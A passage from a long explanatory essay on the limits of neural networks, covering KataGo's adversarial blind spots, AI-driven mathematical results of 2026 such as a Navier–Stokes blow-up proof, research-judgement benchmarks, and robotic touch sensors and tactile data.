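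Nobody seems to have published a repair since then that withstands newly trained attackers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed such attacks among KataGo's known imperfections. Researchers continue to treat KataGo as a standard of good play, which it is in ordinary games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses it this way.

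KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who play normal Go, but it doesn't judge every position at least as well as a person. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, so a single rating for each can't represent these results.

Pelrine's wins show that KataGo and a professional respond differently to a loss. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would watch for it in the next game, whereas KataGo's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. This difference would remain even if people have blind spots of their own, which they may, as nobody has looked for them by training a program on thousands of games against a frozen copy of a professional.

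The failure is not evidence against matrix arithmetic. The adversary is also a network with a search program, and it exploits these positions very well, so weights that can judge them must exist. Self-play hasn't produced weights that can both judge these positions and do everything else KataGo can do.

### What Go supplies for free

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but the rules provided more than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. Silver and colleagues list what it received: the legal moves, the exact result of each move, the scoring, and the fact that turning or reflecting the board changes nothing important. Few of these advantages exist when a hand picks up a wet glass:

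| | Go | Picking up a wet glass |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact and complete | Friction depends on details that nobody has measured |
| Information | Both players see everything | The fingers hide the places where they touch the glass |
| Simulator | An exact copy of the game | An approximation |
| Score | A win or a loss | Breakage is obvious, but a slightly unsafe grip is not |
| Body | Unnecessary | The result depends on skin, joints and muscles |

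AlphaGo didn't even place its own stones. A member of DeepMind's team did that in the match against Lee Sedol.

The exact simulator probably matters most. The 29 million training games contain about six billion moves, and the program simulated 1,600 continuations before each one. A robot arm making one attempt per second would need over 180 years to attempt six billion grasps. Caches to Caches' *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that expanding a tree of moves is trivial in a board game, while predicting even the next few frames of a video is hard.

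Hassabis said much the same in December 2018. He told VentureBeat that "games or board games are quite easy in some ways" because how one state leads to the next is well specified and easy to learn, but that the real world is much trickier (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*).

Later results have weakened some of these conditions. DeepMind's MuZero learns its own model of the game, so it can look ahead without being given the rules. *Two Way Winner* reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat the previous best median score on 57 Atari video games. Programs have also beaten professionals at poker, so hidden information isn't a fundamental obstacle. Mathematics has no opponent or board, but a proof checker can supply exact rules and a clear verdict.

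But MuZero learned its model by playing a huge number of games in exact simulations, where mistakes do no damage and the score is always clear. A model of how a wet glass behaves would have to be learned from real glasses or from a physics simulator that gets contact slightly wrong. If Hassabis meant that planning needs a model specified in advance, he was too cautious, but he was right that a model is much easier to learn from a game.

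## Proving theorems and other work done in symbols

Mathematics, like Go, has exact rules that a computer can check, but it has no short list of legal moves, and a hard problem can occupy people for decades. Language models solved several such problems in 2026, but they are still unreliable at research tasks whose results no program can check, such as choosing a problem to work on.

### How a language model writes

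A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 tokens, each with its own list of numbers, called a vector. In a transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, each layer uses attention to pass information between tokens, then runs a small network on each token's vector separately.

Attention works on tokens much as it does on the squares of a picture, except that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "The glass slipped because it". To continue sensibly, the vector for "it" needs information about the glass. Here is the calculation for three of the five tokens, with vectors of only two numbers. The query for "it" is (2, 1), and multiplying it by each token's key gives the scores:

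| Token | Key | Score | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | (1, 1) | (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3 | 84% | (4, 0) |
| slipped | (0, 1) | (2 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 | 11% | (0, 4) |
| it | (0, 0) | 0 | 4% | (1, 1) |

Mixing the values in these shares gives about (3.4, 0.5), which is close to the value for "glass". The layer adds the result to the vector for "it", so later layers can use the information. Training sets the tables that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. Real models divide the scores by a constant before converting them to shares, and do many of these calculations in parallel in every layer.

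After the last layer, the computer multiplies the final token's vector by a table with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, and the computer converts the scores into probabilities. A short conventional program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

Developers first train the network to predict the next token on an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, trying different approaches and correcting mistakes. Writing out the steps also lets a transformer compute things it can't compute in one pass.

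### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are known but mostly unpublished. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for a later model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had revised the set by then. The new version has 41 private problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so Astra solved 40 of them.

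OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. This probably doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had withheld (55%) than on the others (25%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 87.8% on the new version, although OpenAI had exclusive access to the original set.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on 68 of the open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model was given $300 per question to find a computer-checkable proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. That is far below 97.6%, but no mathematician had solved any of the 68 when the test began.

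### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

A stronger OpenAI model solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, at far greater cost. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids and treat them as continuous rather than made of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't, so this would mean that the equations break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

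OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the model found the answer. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and send messages to other agents in its group. The Clay Institute accepts either a proof that the fluid always stays smooth or a proof that it can break down, so different groups worked on each.

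After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. So staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that the fluid can break down.

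The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner strand. Its centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even though the speed becomes infinite. The outside force acting on the fluid has to remain smooth, because otherwise the force itself would cause the breakdown. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all become huge near the centre of the vortex. The hard part was making these terms cancel so precisely that only a smooth force is left.

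The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, each would have averaged about 41 tokens per second. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, all 130 billion would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

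Some of the credit is disputed. OpenAI began after hearing rumours about unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had used AI tools on a related problem. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In November, as Terence Tao reported, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid can break down without any outside force.

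### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

People had even less influence on a discovery about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the exponential time hypothesis, cleverer methods could lower the base from 2, but the worst-case time would still grow exponentially with n.

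Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the exponential time hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then helped improve the presentation. The model used 14 million output tokens, about 9,000 times fewer than the Navier–Stokes agents used. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

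OpenAI's algorithm may have no practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which would not fit in any computer. Like the universal approximation theorems, OpenAI's result shows that a computation exists without making it usable.

### Proof checkers, code and colleagues

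Conventional programs, rather than matrix arithmetic, did much of the work in these systems. They sampled tokens, delivered messages, looked up documents and ran the agents' code. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic had a Claude model attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and refereed one another's work, which led to a partial result. A proof of the hypothesis itself, found with AI, followed in November.

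Lean, another conventional program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Translating mathematics into a form Lean can check used to be "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate and verify the Navier–Stokes proof. The agents had already found the proof by then, so Lean mainly confirmed that it was correct.

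Using these programs doesn't count against sufficiency in principle, because additions and multiplications can reproduce them too. It also doesn't make the comparison with people unfair, because mathematicians use paper, libraries, computers and colleagues. It would be stranger to test a network without tools against a mathematician who has all of these than to give both the same tools.

Human help is a more serious qualification, because people might have done the hard part. At OpenAI, people chose which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups. No person supplied the vortex construction, but directing research is a large part of a mathematician's work. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence that a model can make a discovery alone, though people had posed the question.

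The results also depend on external checks during training. AlphaGo Zero needed exact rules to determine who had won, and reinforcement learning on mathematics needs a program that checks answers. Human students also get corrections, but far fewer.

### From calculations to research

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. One problem is to calculate, in four-dimensional spacetime, a black hole property that a published paper had calculated in five dimensions. One of that paper's authors took about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Two of the weaker models simply used the five-dimensional formulas.

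GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of less than $3. It seemed to have missed several others until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web search, it got 46. Many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so the network's weights must hold a lot of the physics literature. Each model attempted the set only once, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance.

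Most of these problems extend a known result by known methods. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests whole research projects instead. Its 56 tasks come from physicists' own research, and the instructions resemble what a supervisor might say at the start of a project. An agent has ten hours to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27% of its attempts (46 of 168), and GPT-6 Astra passed 23%.

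Astra's numerical results passed the automatic checks only 39% of the time, so the low scores aren't only due to how the papers were written. Reviewers found that insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48% of its failures. A typical example is checking a result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. Poor expert intuition, such as not recognising the main source of error in an experiment, contributed to 34%. Gaps in knowledge of physics were less common.

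This isn't a direct comparison with people. The physicists' own papers, where available, scored 96% on the same marking criteria, but the physicists had written those criteria. The original projects also took about 270 days each on average, and nobody has tested how many physicists could finish such a project in ten hours.

### Choosing what to work on

Someone has to decide what is worth calculating before doing any calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked for new problems tend to focus on uninteresting details, and that they are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. They present this as their own experience, not a measurement.

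*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated proposals generated by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident about which proposal was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with their choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing.

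When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. These results show that the rapid progress in mathematics hasn't carried over to this task. They aren't evidence that models are getting worse, because with only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score five percentage points above or below 50%.

Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgement, since an unpopular idea may be the best one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limitation because it tests whether models anticipate the research that people later pursue. But it also includes a blinded comparison, in which experts judged AI proposals that matched no later human work to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that no AI had anticipated. Unusual taste therefore does not fully explain the mismatch between AI proposals and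 later human work.

### Long tasks and lasting lessons

Models are also uneven at ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

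Some of these failures may be misunderstandings. Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. Proof checking doesn't test this, because someone has already stated exactly what to prove.

An employee also improves with experience, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can still learn within a session, because everything it has read is part of the input. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, Astra can keep notes and search the earlier parts.

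Notes work well for preserving a theorem or a customer's preferences, but poorly for a skill that nobody can put into words, such as how to catch a ball. A person who practises for a week gets better without looking anything up. To improve at such a skill, a model needs further training, which its developers have to arrange. Fixing one weakness may also leave or create others, as KataGo's ring problem showed.

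### More text than any child hears

Language models need much more text than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much.

The comparison changes if it includes everything a child sees and feels. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 15 trillion tokens carry at most 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. If the senses take in a billion bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, a child receives that much in about 71 hours. But most of this input is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak without the visual part. A model also learns many more languages and facts than a child does, which accounts for part of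 the extra text it needs.

Even so, people seem to need far fewer examples for each thing they learn. That matters more for touch, which has much less training data than text.

### Understanding without a body

One objection to all these results is that a system without a body can manipulate words but can't understand them. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares such a system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. People avoid this problem because they have seen and handled some of the things that words describe.

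Emily Bender and Alexander Koller drew testable conclusions from a similar argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They showed that GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year and trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Six years later, language models were solving Millennium problems. Text evidently contains enough structure for a network to learn how numbers behave, even if it lacks information about what numbers are.

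Defenders can reply that developers now also train models on pictures, and with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers rather than likely words. This is true of GPT-6 Astra, but the prediction about addition was still wrong, and defenders who make this reply concede that a body isn't the only remedy. The sufficiency claim is only about giving the same outputs as a person, so it isn't affected if others reserve the word "understanding" for conscious experience.

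A weaker form of the objection still holds, because bodies supply information that text and pictures mostly leave out. The models that Guo and colleagues tested were often wrong about whether something would fit or was within reach. A model can learn from reading that wet glass is slippery, but how hard to grip a particular wet glass depends on signals from the fingers holding it.

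## The fingertip and artificial skin

Fingers holding a wet glass send the brain several kinds of touch signal at once, and no single type of artificial sensor provides them all. Even so, today's sensors make robots much more successful at tasks that depend on contact. The gains are clearest with objects the robots practised on. Recordings of touch are too scarce and too varied for training on the scale that worked for pictures and text.

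### Four kinds of nerve fibre

Touch starts when something deforms the skin and the nerve endings inside it. Nerve fibres called afferents carry the resulting spikes towards the brain. An afferent's spikes are all about the same size, so it signals a harder press by firing sooner and more often. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch afferents. *A functional spiking neuronal network for tactile sensing pathway* gives their density as about 240 per square centimetre at the fingertip and 58 in the palm.

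Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe four classes. Slowly adapting (SA) afferents keep firing during a steady press, while rapidly adapting (RA) ones fire mainly when something changes:

| Class | Nerve ending | Patch of skin it responds to | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 | Merkel | 2–4 mm across | Edges, curves and fine shape |
| RA1 | Meissner | 3–5 mm across | Small slips and slow flutter |
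| SA2 | Ruffini (disputed) | Large, with blurry borders | Skin stretch and the direction of a pull |
| RA2 | Pacinian | A whole finger or the hand | Fast vibration, such as a pen on paper |

When the glass starts to slide, the movement sets off a burst of spikes in the RA1 afferents, with some from RA2 and SA1. A burst while the fingers squeeze as hard as before indicates slip, and it triggers a reflex that tightens the grip. A sensor that measured only the squeeze would show no change.

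According to *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, touch information is generally spread over many fibres, and recordings from single fibres can be misleading. The class of fibre that is most informative in a small group may not be the most informative in a large one.

The position of the nerve endings also seems to matter. Miki, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Physical Comparison of Biologically Motivated and Counterfactual Sensory Arrangements*, built layered rubber skins with strain gauges in place of Merkel endings and accelerometers in place of Pacinian ones. The most skin-like arrangement, with the gauges near the surface and the accelerometer deeper, did best at detecting light contact, telling one point from two, and recognising textures. One of the other two arrangements had only half as many gauges, so the fairer comparison is with the one that had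 the same number at a greater depth.

Besides measuring pressure, skin has receptors for temperature and pain, as *Synthetic and Bio-Artificial Tactile Sensing* describes. *Human Somatosensory Processing and Artificial Somatosensation* distinguishes receptors for harmless touch from high-threshold receptors for harmful pressure. Skin also repairs itself, which robots' touch sensors generally can't do. It replaces its outer layer every few weeks and closes small cuts within days.

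### How contact becomes numbers

An artificial sensor turns contact into something a chip can measure, such as a voltage. For example, the wearable touch patches that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made in *PanTact* each contain a material whose electrical resistance falls under pressure, connected in series with a fixed 1,000-ohm resistor. A chip converts the resulting voltage into a number from 0 to 4,095.

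Suppose a light press brings the material's resistance to 9,000 ohms. The fixed resistor then gets a tenth of the voltage, and a chip that measures this outputs about 410. If a harder press lowers the resistance to 1,000 ohms, the resistor gets half the voltage and the chip outputs about 2,048. A grid of these sensing points, or taxels, produces a table of numbers, like a very coarse black-and-white photograph, and a network can multiply those numbers by its weights.

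Other sensors use different physical effects. Zhang and Deng compare seven families, with typical values that are only rough. "Straight" below means force directly into the surface, and "sideways" means force along it, as when an object slides or pulls:

| Sensor | What contact changes | Spatial detail | Speed | Force it measures | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Resistance of a squeezed polymer | Millimetres | Tens of Hz | Straight | Readings depend on earlier loads |
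| Capacitive | Gap between two electrodes | Millimetres | About 100 Hz | Mostly straight | Electrical interference |
| Piezoelectric | Voltage across a strained film | Millimetres | Kilohertz | Changes only | No response to steady pressure |
| Barometric | Air pressure at chips inside rubber | Millimetres | Over 100 Hz | Straight | Coarse |
| Magnetic | Magnetic field of a flexible skin | Millimetres | Hundreds of Hz | Straight and sideways | Drifts with age; each new skin needs recalibration |
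| Fluid-filled fingertip | Electrical properties, pressure and temperature | Tens of points per fingertip | About 100 Hz, plus kilohertz vibration | Pressure; the rest needs learned decoding | Expensive |
| Camera behind gel | Picture of the deformed gel | Tens to hundreds of micrometres | 30–60 Hz | Straight and sideways | Bulky and slow; the gel wears out |

In the last type, lights illuminate a soft pad from inside while a camera films its inner surface. An object pressed into the pad leaves an imprint, and a sideways pull shifts marks on the pad. A popular model, the GelSight Mini, has a pad of 18.8 × 14.6 millimetres. *Rosetta Touch* (Hou, Caddeo and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution of 320 × 240 pixels, at which each pixel covers about 0.06 millimetres of the pad. The whole image has 76,800 pixels, while the same area of fingertip skin has about 660 afferents.

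Cameras behind gel already detect finer spatial detail than skin, and piezoelectric films can follow vibrations faster than the roughly 200 Hz at which Pacinian endings are most sensitive. But none of the seven families combines fine detail, kilohertz speed and sideways force. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second misses most of a 200 Hz vibration, which goes through more than six cycles between pictures.

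A network could process far more touch data than a person receives and still lack the vibration that signals a slip. Zhang and Deng quote a textbook estimate that about a million bits of touch information enter the nerves every second. Uncompressed colour video from one GelSight Mini, at the 20 frames per second that Hou and colleagues recorded, amounts to 37 million bits per second.

Engineers could put several sensors in the same finger. The fluid-filled fingertip does something similar, and Zhang and Deng consider it the closest to a human fingertip, but it is expensive and has few sensing points. The missing combination is therefore an engineering problem, and no known law of physics rules it out.

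### Wear and coverage

The soft material that makes a touch sensor sensitive usually wears out long before its electronics do. In *SoTa*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the durability of a capacitive skin for hands that costs less than $10 in materials. After 10,000 presses, it kept about 97% of its original response. Its wiring still conducted after 1,280 tight fists, while one of the copper-based alternatives had broken by 80.

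A person who touched something every five seconds would reach 10,000 touches in about 14 hours. The test is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues haven't yet measured how the skin would hold up over months of work.

According to Zhang and Deng, most robot hands with touch sensors have them only on the fingertip pads, not on the palm or the sides of the fingers, which people use to steer chopsticks and scissors. Covering a whole body is harder than covering a hand. Chen, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* that grids of taxels need more wiring as the area grows and a new design for every curved surface.

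Their alternative is a continuous sheet of conductive plastic, 3D-printed to fit the robot. Contact changes the voltages at the edge of the sheet, and a computer estimates where the contact is in a single linear step, by multiplying the voltage changes by a matrix. This calculation replaces some of the wiring, but it can't recover details that don't affect the voltages at the edge.

### What touch adds to a robot's success

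Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTacTune*, added touch to robots that had learned to work by sight. They first trained a policy, a network that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements, for each of four tasks, using 50 human demonstrations per task. Each policy controlled an arm with a gripper using images from an external camera.

Then the robot practised with a GelSight Mini on its gripper. The visual policy stayed fixed, while a second, smaller network used the touch signals to learn corrections to the robot's movements. A program rewarded progress towards the goal and a firm grasp, and a person marked each success. The robot also had a crude substitute for pain. If the gel deformed too much, the robot received a large penalty and had to start again.

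| Task | Before practice | After practice with sight only | After practice with touch | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a hole | 40% | 60% | 100% | 50 min |
| Plug in a charger | 10% | 30% | 100% | 40 min |
| Open a bottle cap with a tool | 5% | 40% | 90% | 60 min |
| Lever open a small box | 5% | 20% | 85% | 80 min |

These are large gains, but touch doesn't explain all of them. Practice with sight alone raised the average from 15% to 37.5%. The sight-only robot was also trained by a different method from the one that reached 93.75%, so the remaining difference can't be attributed to touch alone. Another robot had touch but was less well prepared when its training began, and it averaged only 52.5%.

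Each percentage comes from 20 attempts, so 100% doesn't mean that the robot never fails. A robot that failed one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

How a robot learns to use touch also matters. On the peg task, three types of policy that learned from demonstrations with touch succeeded in 45% to 65% of attempts, even with 90 demonstrations instead of 50. The same types succeeded in 75% to 90% when Yu and colleagues had them practice with touch.

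The SoTa skin has 202 taxels spread over the fingers and palm. Yang and colleagues trained policies with and without it on three tasks: turning a box, lifting one thin cup from a stack, and inserting a plug. Each policy made 40 attempts in each condition. Touch improved success on all three tasks with the objects from training. With unfamiliar objects or set-ups, it helped a lot with turning boxes, didn't help with inserting plugs, and made the robot worse at lifting cups.

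This is probably because the robot had trained on only one object per task. A broad push against a box feels similar for boxes of different sizes, but contact with a cup's edge depends on its exact shape. To add variety, the researchers recorded people doing the same tasks with other objects while wearing a glove with a matching skin. Training with these recordings as well raised average success from 22.8% to 45.9%. Both robots in that comparison had touch, so the increase comes from the human demonstrations and the training that used them.

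**Arms and body.** Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-VLaT*, dressed a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, in a touch-sensitive garment and sleeves with 624 working taxels. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, a network already trained on images, text and robot movements that takes pictures and an instruction and outputs actions. The researchers trained one version without touch, one with touch, and one that also learned to predict what the robot would feel and see over the next 80 milliseconds:

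| Task | No touch | Touch | Touch and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk while someone presses its back | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Sweep objects across a table | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Hold a basket while someone fills it | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Hug a person and let go | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Clear a table and carry the rubbish to a bin | 30% | 50% | 55% |

The averages are 32%, 68% and 75%. The first task inflates the difference, because a robot that can't sense touch on its back can't detect when it should walk. Without that task, the averages are 40%, 63.8% and 72.5%, with 80 attempts for each version. The increase from 40% to 63.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the further 8.7 points from prediction could be.

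In the basket task, the robot without touch pressed hard on the basket from the start and barely adjusted as people added objects. With touch and prediction, it held the basket more gently and responded to each new load.

**Touch without sight.** In *WT-UMI*, Jang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid that used no camera. Its policy received hand positions and pressure maps from the palms and chest. After training on human and robot demonstrations, it turned a yoga ball and a pillow in all 25 attempts each, and a bucket in 80% of attempts. The objects started in its arms, so it didn't have to find them. There was no comparison without touch, so the results show that touch can guide this kind of work but not how much it helped.

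### The shortage of touch data

Touch sensors have no common data format, whereas photographs from millions of cameras can go into one training set because they all become the same kind of pixel grid. A resistive pad outputs a pressure map, a magnetic skin outputs forces in three directions, and a camera behind gel outputs pictures of the gel. A policy trained with one sensor usually needs new demonstrations for another.

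Researchers also have to collect touch data by touching things, and their datasets are orders of magnitude smaller than those for video. FTP-1, the policy that Yang and colleagues started from, had learned from about 3,000 hours of demonstrations, which is less time than most one-year-olds have spent awake and touching things. The demonstrations used 21 touch sensors, and FTP-1 needed a separate input network for each type of sensor.

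Some of the recordings are also poor examples of how to handle objects, because people who teleoperate a robot often can't feel what it touches. Jang and colleagues compared demonstrations of turning a yoga ball and found that the forces changed about five times as fast when people teleoperated a robot as when they used their own arms.

*Rosetta Touch* is an attempt to connect data from different touch sensors. Hou and colleagues built a machine that presses the same shapes into three types of camera-based sensor: DIGIT, GelSight Mini and Daimon. The machine controls force instead of depth, because pushing equally far into a soft gel and a stiff one produces different forces. During a steady press, it keeps the force perpendicular to the sensor's surface within 0.08 newtons of the target, about the weight of 8 grams.

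The machine presses lightly at first, increases to a chosen force, holds it for one second, and releases. It applies 15 force patterns at each of 63 points, or 945 presses per shape. With 23 shapes and three sensors, plus a few extra units for testing, the total is 65,805 presses. An earlier collection, ToucHD-Force, has 722,000 pairs of touch and force readings, but it measured the forces without making them the same for every sensor.

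The researchers used part of the new data to train a network that turns readings from all three sensors into one shared list of numbers. Using data from one sensor, they fitted a weighted sum that estimates force from that list, then applied it to the other two. On shapes the network had never seen, it worked almost as well as a weighted sum fitted to each sensor directly.

The network was less accurate on some other units of the same models. It worked as well on a second Daimon as on the first, but lost some accuracy for sideways force on a second GelSight Mini and did much worse on two new DIGITs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, its estimates of straight force scored 0.62 and −0.02 on the new DIGITs, compared with 0.95 on the original. The network had learned the peculiarities of one DIGIT, so future recordings will use two units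 of every model.

As of November 2026, the recordings also contained no slips, the event that matters most for holding a glass. Hou and colleagues kept the sideways force below the level at which any shape would slip, so that every press was repeatable. The team plans to add patterns of force that resemble lifting and carrying. The data is available on request, and a full public release will follow.

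Zhang and Deng propose a more general format, a map of the perpendicular and sideways force at every point on the skin. Most types of sensor could supply this at least approximately. But the map would leave out vibration, texture and temperature, so it would be closer to a common format for grip force than for everything a fingertip detects.

### Does touch need an engineered front end?

The lack of a common format is central to the case that Brooks made in September 2025 against training humanoids mainly on video. People often cite speech recognition, image recognition and language models as proof that a network can learn almost anything from enough raw data. Brooks argues that in all three, engineers first put the data into a helpful form:

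- Speech systems typically cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed.
- Image networks receive pixels in a grid that preserves which ones are neighbours, and many then use convolution.
- Language models receive text as tokens, which come from writing, an old technology for storing speech.

Engineers developed much of the technology for recording sound, images and text so that people could hear, see or read something at another place or time. Brooks says nobody has developed equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back. He concludes that companies training robots on videos of hands are collecting the wrong data because they don't know what to record.

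Vision transformers can match convolutional networks without most of the structure built into those networks, which counts against the claim that such front ends are necessary. Wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook researchers published in 2020, is a similar counterexample for speech because it learns from the raw sound wave.

That reply is weaker for touch, because networks with less built-in structure need more data, and touch recordings are scarce. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what networks can learn from today's recordings than about what they can learn in principle.

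Vision models can also process touch data. A camera behind gel produces images, and Jang and colleagues fed pressure maps into a vision transformer. Yu and colleagues found that elaborate processing wasn't always necessary. On the peg and charger tasks, a small network trained from scratch on the positions of marks on the gel worked about as well as the best of three networks pretrained on touch images. These tasks were narrow and involved a lot of practice, so a general household robot might still need something better.

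Brooks's account of touch technology has one partial exception. *Tactile Robotics* (Lepora, 2025) describes how, in the 1960s, Thomas Strickler at MIT put a camera behind a flexible skin and sent the image to a television, so that the operator of a distant robot could see what it was touching. The system captured and transmitted touch, but only as a picture. In 1980 Marvin Minsky complained that nothing could yet "translate feel into feel", which is close to what Brooks says is missing.

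Robots can do some useful work without a sense of touch. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels doesn't require much force or precision, and that a camera can see whether the gripper is holding the cloth. Xu and colleagues used touch only in training. People wore touch patches on their forearms and knees while moving objects, and a policy learned to predict where and when contact should happen. The robot that carried out these plans had no touch sensors on its body.

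The robot pressed on things by aiming slightly past their surface. Suppose its arm pushes with 5 newtons for every centimetre it falls short of its target. To press with 10 newtons, it aims 2 centimetres inside the object. If the object is 1 centimetre farther away than estimated, the arm will press with only 5 newtons, and without a touch sensor the robot may not detect the error. That is accurate enough for pushing a box but not for holding a thin cup.

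Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A standard policy turns current sensor readings directly into an action, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. The robot that Yu and colleagues trained already does a simple version of this, using touch to correct the general movement supplied by its visual policy, but its plan covers only one short task.

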